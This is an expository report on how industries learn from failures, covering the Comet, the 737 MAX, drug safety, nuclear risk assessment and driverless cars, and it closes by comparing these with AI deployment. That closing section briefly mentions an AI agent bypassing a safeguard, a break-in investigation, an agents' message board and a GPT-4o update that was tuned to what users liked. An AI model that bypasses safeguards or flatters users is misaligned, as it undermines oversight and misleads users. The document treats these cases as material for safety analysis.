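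De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure. British rules required a cabin to survive only one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, according to the official inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955). The company and outside experts believed that a cabin that survived the higher pressure would not fail from fatigue in service.

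In 1953, after regulators began to worry about fatigue in cabins, de Havilland pressurised its Comet test section about 16,000 more times, until it cracked at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring because the company planned for a life of 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while de Havilland modified them to guard against every cause anyone had thought of, including fatigue in the wings. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. De Havilland had made the modifications without knowing why the first plane broke up, and they did not address the actual fault, which was fatigue in the cabin.

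Investigators then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights, and its cabin burst at a window corner after 1,830 simulated ones. Wreckage from Elba showed a fatigue crack at a similar window in the roof. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft only 900.

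*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the Federal Aviation Administration, America's air regulator, explains why the 1953 fatigue test had gone so well. De Havilland had run it on a piece of cabin already used for a strength test. The overpressure in that earlier test had permanently changed the metal at the window corners, where stress was highest, and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been strengthened this way. Since 1956, British rules have required manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a cabin they have not already used for strength tests.

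Even a test on a fresh cabin might have been misleading, because two cabins of the same design can have very different fatigue lives. The cabin tested in the tank lasted more than three times as many flights as the one that failed near Naples. In *Comet Inquiry* (1954), the New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported that a lawyer asked the government's structures expert what safe life he would infer from a failure at 9,000 hours, roughly what the tank aircraft had reached. The expert replied that he "shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all".

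### Sixty years of safer flying

The Comet returned to airline service after four years, in a new version. Other manufacturers learned from its failure, and flying became much safer over the following decades. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports figures by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra for the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight.

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
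|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

More recent figures from the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), also show fatal accidents becoming rarer. Airlines had one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. In 2025 there were 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights. Deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, but two crashes accounted for more than 77 per cent of them, so a single year's total is a poor guide to the trend.

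Learning from accidents does not explain all of this. Barnett also credits new technology, such as collision-warning systems, as well as training and regulators' work. Some of that technology was a response to crashes, so the contributions are hard to separate. Lessons also spread unevenly. In 2018–2022, the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best, although all of them could read the same accident reports.

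### Investigations and confidential reports

The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, makes the country where an airliner crashes responsible for investigating, in order to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It is independent of the regulator, the FAA, which matters because the FAA's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. The board can demand evidence from manufacturers and airlines, and it publishes its findings, but it can only recommend that the FAA make changes.

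This system has gaps too. IATA found that only 63 per cent of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023 had been completed in line with countries' treaty obligations. The share was 81 per cent in Russia and its neighbours and 19 per cent in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate.

Crash investigators arrive after people have died. America's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash before which someone could have acted. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

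The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts read each one, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove identifying details. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also put reports into a public database and share lessons in a newsletter.

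People also have a selfish reason to report. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, the count doesn't measure how often a given mistake occurs, but a single good report can reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed switch.

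### Downer's explanation of airliner safety

Butler and Finelli showed that no test of practical length can prove that an airliner's critical systems meet the target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Yet airliners seem to come close to that target. In *Rational Accidents*, John Downer (2024) tries to explain how engineers can achieve reliability that their tests cannot prove.

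He answers that they know it mainly from service. A manufacturer changes its designs slowly, so each new airliner closely resembles ones that have already flown for tens of millions of hours. When one crashes, investigators find out why, and engineers correct the fault across the whole family of aircraft. The service record of the earlier aircraft is then evidence about the new one, and no laboratory could have produced that record. Tests and calculations still matter, but on this account they work as well as they do because decades of crashes have shown engineers which of their assumptions were wrong.

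Downer's earlier paper *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) examines Aloha Airlines flight 243. In 1988 a large part of the roof tore off this 19-year-old Boeing 737 in flight, and the escaping air swept a flight attendant to her death. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a crack would run a short way and then turn, letting air out safely, and had tested part of a fuselage through 150,000 pressurization cycles. But years of damp, salty air had weakened the aircraft's glued joints, and many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up. Downer calls this kind of accident an *epistemic accident*, one that happens because engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be false. He argues that such accidents are unavoidable in principle and more likely in new kinds of machines.

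A safety record with no deaths is weaker evidence when it covers few flights. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew for more than 24 years without a passenger death. Then one crashed near Paris in July 2000, and because the small fleet had made so few flights, its fatal accident rate went from the best of any airliner to the worst.

Downer concludes that aviation's methods transfer poorly to technologies such as nuclear reactors, which have few units, varied designs and failures too destructive to learn from in this way. The argument may not hold strictly even for aircraft. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, was a big change because its fuselage is largely carbon fibre instead of aluminium, and that fuselage has a good record. However, manufacturers had already used such materials in tails and other parts for decades, so the 787 fits Downer's account better than it first appears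 to.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX seemed to have the kind of inheritance that Downer describes, since it was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. But larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Fifty years of safe flights by earlier 737s were no evidence about what would happen when that sensor failed.

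On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond. The agency had already decided that Boeing would have to change the software.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that on 3 December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unfixed. Even with the directive in force, the MAX could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, which brought the fleet to 387.

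The estimate is a weaker case for grounding than it sounds, because it covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. If all of them flew for the full period, that would be 144,000 aircraft-years, with about one crash for every 9,600. Some 350 aircraft flying from December to July would add up to about 200 aircraft-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was therefore about 2 per cent.

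Those figures depended on the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly when MCAS malfunctioned, but the evidence for this was poor. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same malfunction on its previous flight, when the crew recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. So one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had failed to recover. Two cases are far too few to establish a rate, but if half of all crews would fail instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes would be 50 times as high, and the chance of another crash before July would rise from 2 per cent to about 65 per cent.

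Boeing also had evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the malfunction and described the outcome as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no sign that the company had told the FAA.

American pilots complained too, including through NASA's reporting system. One wrote in November 2018 that the flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient". The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee that he had not known the details of his agency's crash estimate. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

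On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Other countries' regulators grounded the aircraft within a day or two. The FAA followed on 13 March and did not let the MAX carry passengers again for 20 months. Steve Dickson, a later FAA administrator, defended the original decision to Congress, and Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. The Columbian, a Washington state newspaper, reports that a National Academies of Sciences panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's risk method. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel.

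Much of the process for learning from use had worked. The Lion Air crash exposed the fault, investigators identified MCAS within weeks, and the FAA had the power to ground the fleet. But the FAA treated pilots as a reliable safeguard while it waited for the repair, and the most useful evidence against that assumption was in Boeing's files.

### What drug trials can miss

Drug companies test a new medicine on people in three phases before approval. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2 they try it on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and assign the treatments at random so that the groups differ only by chance. Studies after approval make up phase 4.

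These trials still involve few people compared with the number who will take a successful drug. Fortune (2017) reports that most trials for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of including even one case. If a million people then take it, about 100 will have liver failure. A harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in a six-month trial of any size. Companies also tend to leave out pregnant women, frail people and patients who take many other drugs, though some of them will use the medicine later.

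The rate at which regulators find new risks after approval is a good measure of what trials miss. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted three kinds of event up to February 2017: withdrawals for safety reasons, new *boxed warnings* (the most prominent warning on an American drug label), and public safety announcements by the FDA. Half of the drugs had at least 11.7 years of follow-up.

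The researchers found 123 such events affecting 71 of the drugs, or 32 per cent: 61 boxed warnings, 59 announcements and three withdrawals. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval. So about a third of new drugs turned out to have a risk serious enough for an official alert, but in nearly every case doctors kept prescribing the drug with better information.

Safety events were about twice as frequent for drugs that the FDA had approved close to its own deadline. They were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with *accelerated approval*, which lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients on early signs of benefit. Haste may not have caused the extra events, since drugs for serious diseases may be more dangerous, or doctors may watch patients taking them more closely. Still, we would expect this pattern if having less evidence before approval left more problems to find afterwards.

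A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69 per cent) had safety actions after approval. But most of these actions were additions to the label's ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the drugs had a boxed warning, an announcement or a withdrawal. Withdrawals were somewhat more common in Canada, where *How safe are new drugs?* found that companies or regulators had removed 22 of the 528 drugs approved between 1990 and 2009.

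#### How few reactions doctors report

After a drug is approved, much of what regulators learn about it comes from doctors and patients who choose to report suspected reactions. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with a fuller count from another source, such as hospital records. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. Even in studies of specific serious reactions, the median was 85 per cent.

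At a reporting rate of 6 per cent, a drug reaction will occur about 17 times on average before the first report. One report is usually not enough, because patients fall ill for many reasons and a doctor who sees a single case can seldom tell whether the drug was responsible. American drug makers must by law report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, but they can report only the reactions they hear about.

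### Thalidomide and Vioxx

In October 1957 the German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative. West Germany then had no law requiring companies to prove their drugs safe. Grünenthal had not studied the drug's effects in pregnancy, but it promoted thalidomide as harmless, and many women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often with shortened or missing limbs, and many died soon after birth.

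Thalidomide stayed on sale in Germany for four years. In 1961, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately linked it to malformations in newborns, and its manufacturer, Grünenthal, withdrew it that November. The two doctors noticed the link partly because such malformations were otherwise so rare that a few cases stood out. Even so, the harm took months to appear because the mothers had taken the drug early in pregnancy.

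Most American women avoided thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA from September 1960, thought the evidence of safety was too thin and kept asking for more. Reports from Britain that the drug damaged patients' nerves added to her doubts. While she held out, doctors elsewhere discovered that it harmed unborn children, so the United States learned of the danger from the drug's use in other countries.

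The United States did not escape thalidomide completely. The drug's American distributor had given out more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors in what it called a trial, and many doctors kept no proper records. The FDA later identified 17 affected births. Limiting access had kept the number of victims small, but a trial run this way could hardly have revealed the danger. In 1962 Congress tightened control of such trials, required companies to show that drugs worked, and made them report adverse reactions.

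Merck's painkiller Vioxx had much better testing. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after trials in thousands of patients. A further trial, published in November 2000, compared it with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 people with arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had 20 heart attacks, and those on naproxen had four.

Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart rather than Vioxx harming it. The trial could not show which was true because no group took a placebo. But Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the results of the existing trials and found that, by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had already had about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those in the comparison groups. They also found that any protection from naproxen was too small to explain the difference.

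The FDA and Merck negotiated over the wording of a warning until April 2002. The FDA could not order one until Congress gave it that power in 2007. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the Vioxx group as in the placebo group. More than 80 million people had taken the drug. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from trials to the whole population, and their estimate covers all five years Vioxx was on the market, not only the years of delay.

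Reports from doctors would probably never have settled whether the painkiller caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect the drug. To detect an increase in a common illness, researchers need a comparable group of people who did not take the drug.

### Which of these features AI has

Downer's argument depends on stable designs, which AI systems do not have. A popular chatbot builds up experience much faster than any airliner, but its developer may replace the model within months. OpenAI's results with Deployment Simulation suggest that some of the record still applies when the change is modest. MCAS is a reason for caution in judging whether a change is modest. Boeing presented the MAX as a small step from its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the GPT-4o update of April 2025 too subtle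 to announce, but in both cases the failure was in the part that had changed.

Independent investigation is also weaker in AI. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's agreement, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board does not need Boeing's agreement to investigate a crash. The difference would matter most for records that a company has reason not to volunteer, such as the record of the test pilot's ten-second response.

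The reporting duties in the EU and California are more like the duty on drug makers than like NASA's system. An engineer who sees an agent bypass a safeguard without causing harm has no body like NASA to report it to in confidence. NASA's system would be cheap to copy and would suit near misses with AI agents, which engineers often notice at work.

Unlike drug companies, AI developers that run their own models can search millions of conversations without waiting for a doctor to fill in a form. This should make them more likely to detect faults that are visible in the text. It helps less with a harm like that of Vioxx. For example, OpenAI has estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made any of them ill. A developer could find out more by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing how people fare.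 OpenAI ran such a comparison before the GPT-4o update, but it measured how much people liked the replies.

AI compares best with aviation and medicine in how easily a developer can withdraw a system, as long as it has kept the weights to itself. It can replace a model for every user in a day or two, while an airline has to park its aircraft and a drug company has to recall pills from people's homes. AI regulators have less power to withdraw a system than the FAA or today's FDA, although the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Fast withdrawal helps only once somebody decides to act. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, but four and a half months after the first.

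## What nuclear power and driverless cars show about costly failures

Airlines and drug regulators learned much of what they know from failures that killed people. The nuclear industry can't rely on learning that way, because the world has only about 400 power reactors and one accident can force more than 100,000 people from their homes. A driverless car company can survive many small collisions, but a single bad one can close it. Both industries therefore try to learn about major accidents from calculations and minor events.

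### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear fuel still gives off heat after a reactor shuts down. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and begins to melt, the worst form of *core damage*. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, first estimated the odds of a catastrophe by polling experts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the commission put the chance of one worst-case accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

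The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, replaced the poll with a calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes it as the first full-scale use of *probabilistic risk assessment*, which works roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and estimate how often each happens.
2. For each event, they work out which safety systems would have to fail before the core melted.
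3. They break each system down into pumps, valves and human actions, and estimate how often each of these fails.
4. They multiply the probabilities along each path to a meltdown, then add up the paths.

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. Engineers can estimate this by multiplying these figures, without seeing a meltdown. But the multiplication is valid only if they allow for causes that could disable several safeguards at once, and the total leaves out any path that nobody listed. The NRC's summary of the study has a section on how the researchers could know that they had included every accident.

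The study estimated one core meltdown in 20,000 *reactor-years* (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators most. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method in 1978 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

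Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after its operators misunderstood a small leak. According to a history by the NRC, the accident restored the study's reputation. The history also says the study's method was good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses, but gave realistic odds only when engineers had enough data and imagination. The accident is better evidence that the method could find weaknesses than that the study's estimate of the odds was right.

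### Predicted and observed meltdowns

*Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* (WASH-1400 is the study's official number) estimates that American reactors had accumulated about 400 reactor-years of operation by the time of the accident. It found the accident consistent with the study's estimate for a release of radioactivity of that size. The accident is harder to reconcile with the study's predicted rate of meltdowns, which implies only a 2 per cent chance of one in 400 reactor-years.

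The world's reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, long enough for one meltdown on average at the study's rate. The usual list has three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. The last column below gives the chance of seeing at least that many if the study's rate were correct and meltdowns were independent.

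| Way of counting | Reactor-years | Meltdowns | Observed rate | Chance at the study's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to March 1979 | 400 | 1 | 1 in 400 | 2% |
| United States to 2026 | about 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| World, by accident | about 20,000 | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| World, by reactor | about 20,000 | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The bottom row looks damning partly because it counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent accidents, although one tsunami caused them all. Counting Fukushima once avoids that mistake but hides that a single hazard can destroy several reactors. People also disagree about which reactors to count. The study analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Leaving Chernobyl out lowers the rate, while adding partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, raises it.

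By most counts, meltdowns have been a few times as common as the study predicted. The American record alone can't rule out the study's prediction, because one accident is too few to estimate a rate precisely.

The makers of newer reactors have published much lower estimates. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, quotes the physicist M.V. Ramana, who argues that the historical record is a reason to doubt two of them: one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for Areva's EPR, and one in about two million for Westinghouse's AP1000. The new designs may well be safer than the reactors that melted, but their operating record is too short to confirm these numbers. By the rule of three, EPRs would need 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident to support Areva's claim, which would take 12,000 years with 400 of them running.

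### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, another American plant had almost the same accident without the meltdown. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes what followed in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded until a relief valve opened. The valve stayed open after the pressure dropped, so coolant kept escaping.

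The operators had no gauge that showed how much water covered the core. They judged it from the water level in a connected tank, but that level rose even as the reactor lost water. Thinking there was too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes, they found that the water was leaking through an open valve and blocked the leak. The reactor was new and running at only 9 per cent of full power, so the fuel survived.

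Three Mile Island was at nearly full power on 28 March 1979 when it lost feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. Its operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do. They took more than two hours to block the leak, and about half the core melted. Kemeny (1979), who chaired the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate, called the fault that started the accident "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*.

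Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors, and its engineers had understood the danger. In November 1977 one of them, Joseph Kelly, proposed telling operators at other plants when to leave the emergency cooling on. His colleague Bert Dunn warned in February 1978 that the same event at full power could have damaged the core. The company was still debating the advice when Three Mile Island melted down in 1979. Later that year, the NRC memo *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* responded to newspaper reports that timely warnings could have prevented the accident or made it much less serious.

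Engineers had noticed and diagnosed the fault that Davis-Besse exposed, but communication to others failed, as it had when United Airlines had no way to warn TWA's pilots. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026. Its staff saw an agents' message board in May, but in July its leaders did not know how significant that sighting was.

### INPO and the sharing of minor events

The companies that ran America's nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. GAO, Congress's audit office, explains in *NRC's Relationship With INPO* how INPO collected information about events at individual plants, picked out the significant ones, and sent reports to the rest of the industry when the same thing could happen elsewhere. INPO also inspected plants against standards that went beyond the legal minimum set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

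Competing companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger, and he judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. INPO keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential, which helps managers speak frankly but makes it harder for outsiders to check his conclusion.

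American reactors became much more reliable. On average they produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. This is only indirect evidence of safety, although a plant that rarely breaks down needs its safety systems less often. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules and companies improved their training over the same years, and no comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO.

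Some of the best evidence that lessons spread comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry. Its report *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* found plant owners inspecting equipment and training staff to prevent problems that other plants had experienced. But Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater again in June 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005) reported that the plant's main pumps had shown signs of trouble for several weeks and that nobody had fixed the problem. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nationally, the NRC reported 15 special inspections in 2011 after safety or security problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2011* (2012) blamed many of the events on owners who had tolerated known problems.

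So INPO made it more likely that a plant would hear about a fault, but it couldn't guarantee that the plant would fix it. There is also a limit to what people can learn from minor events. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviews the reports that plants must file and looks for *precursors*, which it defines as events that completed part of an identified sequence of failures leading to core damage. Analysts may therefore not recognise an early step in a sequence they haven't thought of.

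### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and its backup generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high came over defences built for waves of less than six metres. It flooded most of the generators and the equipment that distributed their power, so three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

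If a tsunami like the one that hit Fukushima in 2011 strikes a coast once in 1,000 years, a plant that runs there for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of being hit by one. Decades of smooth operation at Fukushima were therefore very weak evidence that the plant could survive a large tsunami, and a complete record of every faulty pump would not have provided better evidence. The wave also disabled several backups at once, whereas calculations of how much safety backups add assume that they fail independently.

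Other kinds of evidence had pointed to the danger. Geologists had found sand that a great tsunami left on the same coast in 869. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, received a calculation that waves there could reach 15.7 metres, but it asked for further study and did not raise its defences. A storm had also flooded safety equipment at France's Blayais plant in 1999, a minor event of a similar kind. Fukushima is a good reason to look beyond a plant's own history for rare hazards, but it also shows that finding one is of little use if the owner waits for stronger proof before acting.

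### How driverless cars enter service

Driverless cars produce far more data than reactors, and developers can widen their use gradually. Developers usually start with simulation, where the software drives through virtual streets and reconstructed crashes. Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about accidents that people cause, but they don't cover crashes that only software would cause.

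Next, the cars drive on real roads with a safety driver who can take over. When the driver does take over, engineers can simulate what would have happened otherwise. This stage still carries risk. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

The developer then removes the driver but limits where and when the cars run. Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, by which time the company had added San Francisco and Los Angeles. It kept the cars off freeways in those years. It later started a freeway service, but paused it in several cities in May 2026 to improve how the cars handled construction sites. The Tucson news report *Data* notes that federal records showed no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction, so Waymo appears to have acted on the problem there before it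 caused a crash.

Waymo says it approves each new version of its software through a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. It then uses crash data from the road to check whether that process worked. Waymo also cites a RAND model of the harm that early release could prevent, though its own process requires a car to pass before it carries anyone.

### Waymo's crash record

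The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, matched Waymo's driving to human driving in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same times of day. They used police and traffic data from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. These are the differences in how often vehicles were involved in a crash:

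| Outcome | Waymo compared with humans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The matching matters because Waymo drives a lot in city centres late at night, when people crash more. It raised the human crash rate used for comparison by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Even without it, Waymo's injury crash rate would have been roughly 70 to 75 per cent below that of human drivers. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts the difference at 359 fewer injury crashes, just over half of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

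The size of the advantage depends on the type of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles, which sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's running totals, which reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026, show the same pattern. These totals are adjusted for location but not time of day.

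| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The smaller gain in the last row makes sense because driving carefully can keep a car from hitting the one in front but does less to keep it from being hit from behind.

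Waymo made all these comparisons itself, taking only the human data from public sources, so an outside check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, read the federal crash reports themselves. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75.

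They made subjective judgements about which crashes to count, and did not match the two groups by time of day or speed limit. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 3 per cent higher than the human one. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. No other company published enough mileage data to be included, so these results don't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

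#### What the record cannot yet show about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have 1.1 over 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

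At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in at least two. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a man in another car. That September a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him. If those were the only two, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 6 per cent chance of being in two or fewer. That is encouraging but just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the result depends on the human rate used. Waymo found that drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston.

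The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but Waymo changed its cars' software over those miles. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. The totals are therefore good evidence about Waymo's past service and how it approves software, but weaker evidence about its latest version.

### Cruise

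On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but they did not mention it and relied on a video to show it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, while Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. On 24 October, California suspended the company's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later. It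 had admitted filing a false report by the time General Motors gave up on its robotaxis in December 2024.

Cruise's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is normally sensible after a side impact because it clears the road. Teoh and colleagues judged 91 of Cruise's 141 reported crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report. Pulling over after such minor crashes would rarely have hurt anyone, so a long record of them could have made the behaviour look safe.

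Cruise was unlikely to have discovered the fault sooner from the miles its cars had driven. When it recalled its 950 cars to change the software, it estimated that a similar crash could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of at least one such crash by then was between 5 and 40 per cent.

### When minor events predict major ones

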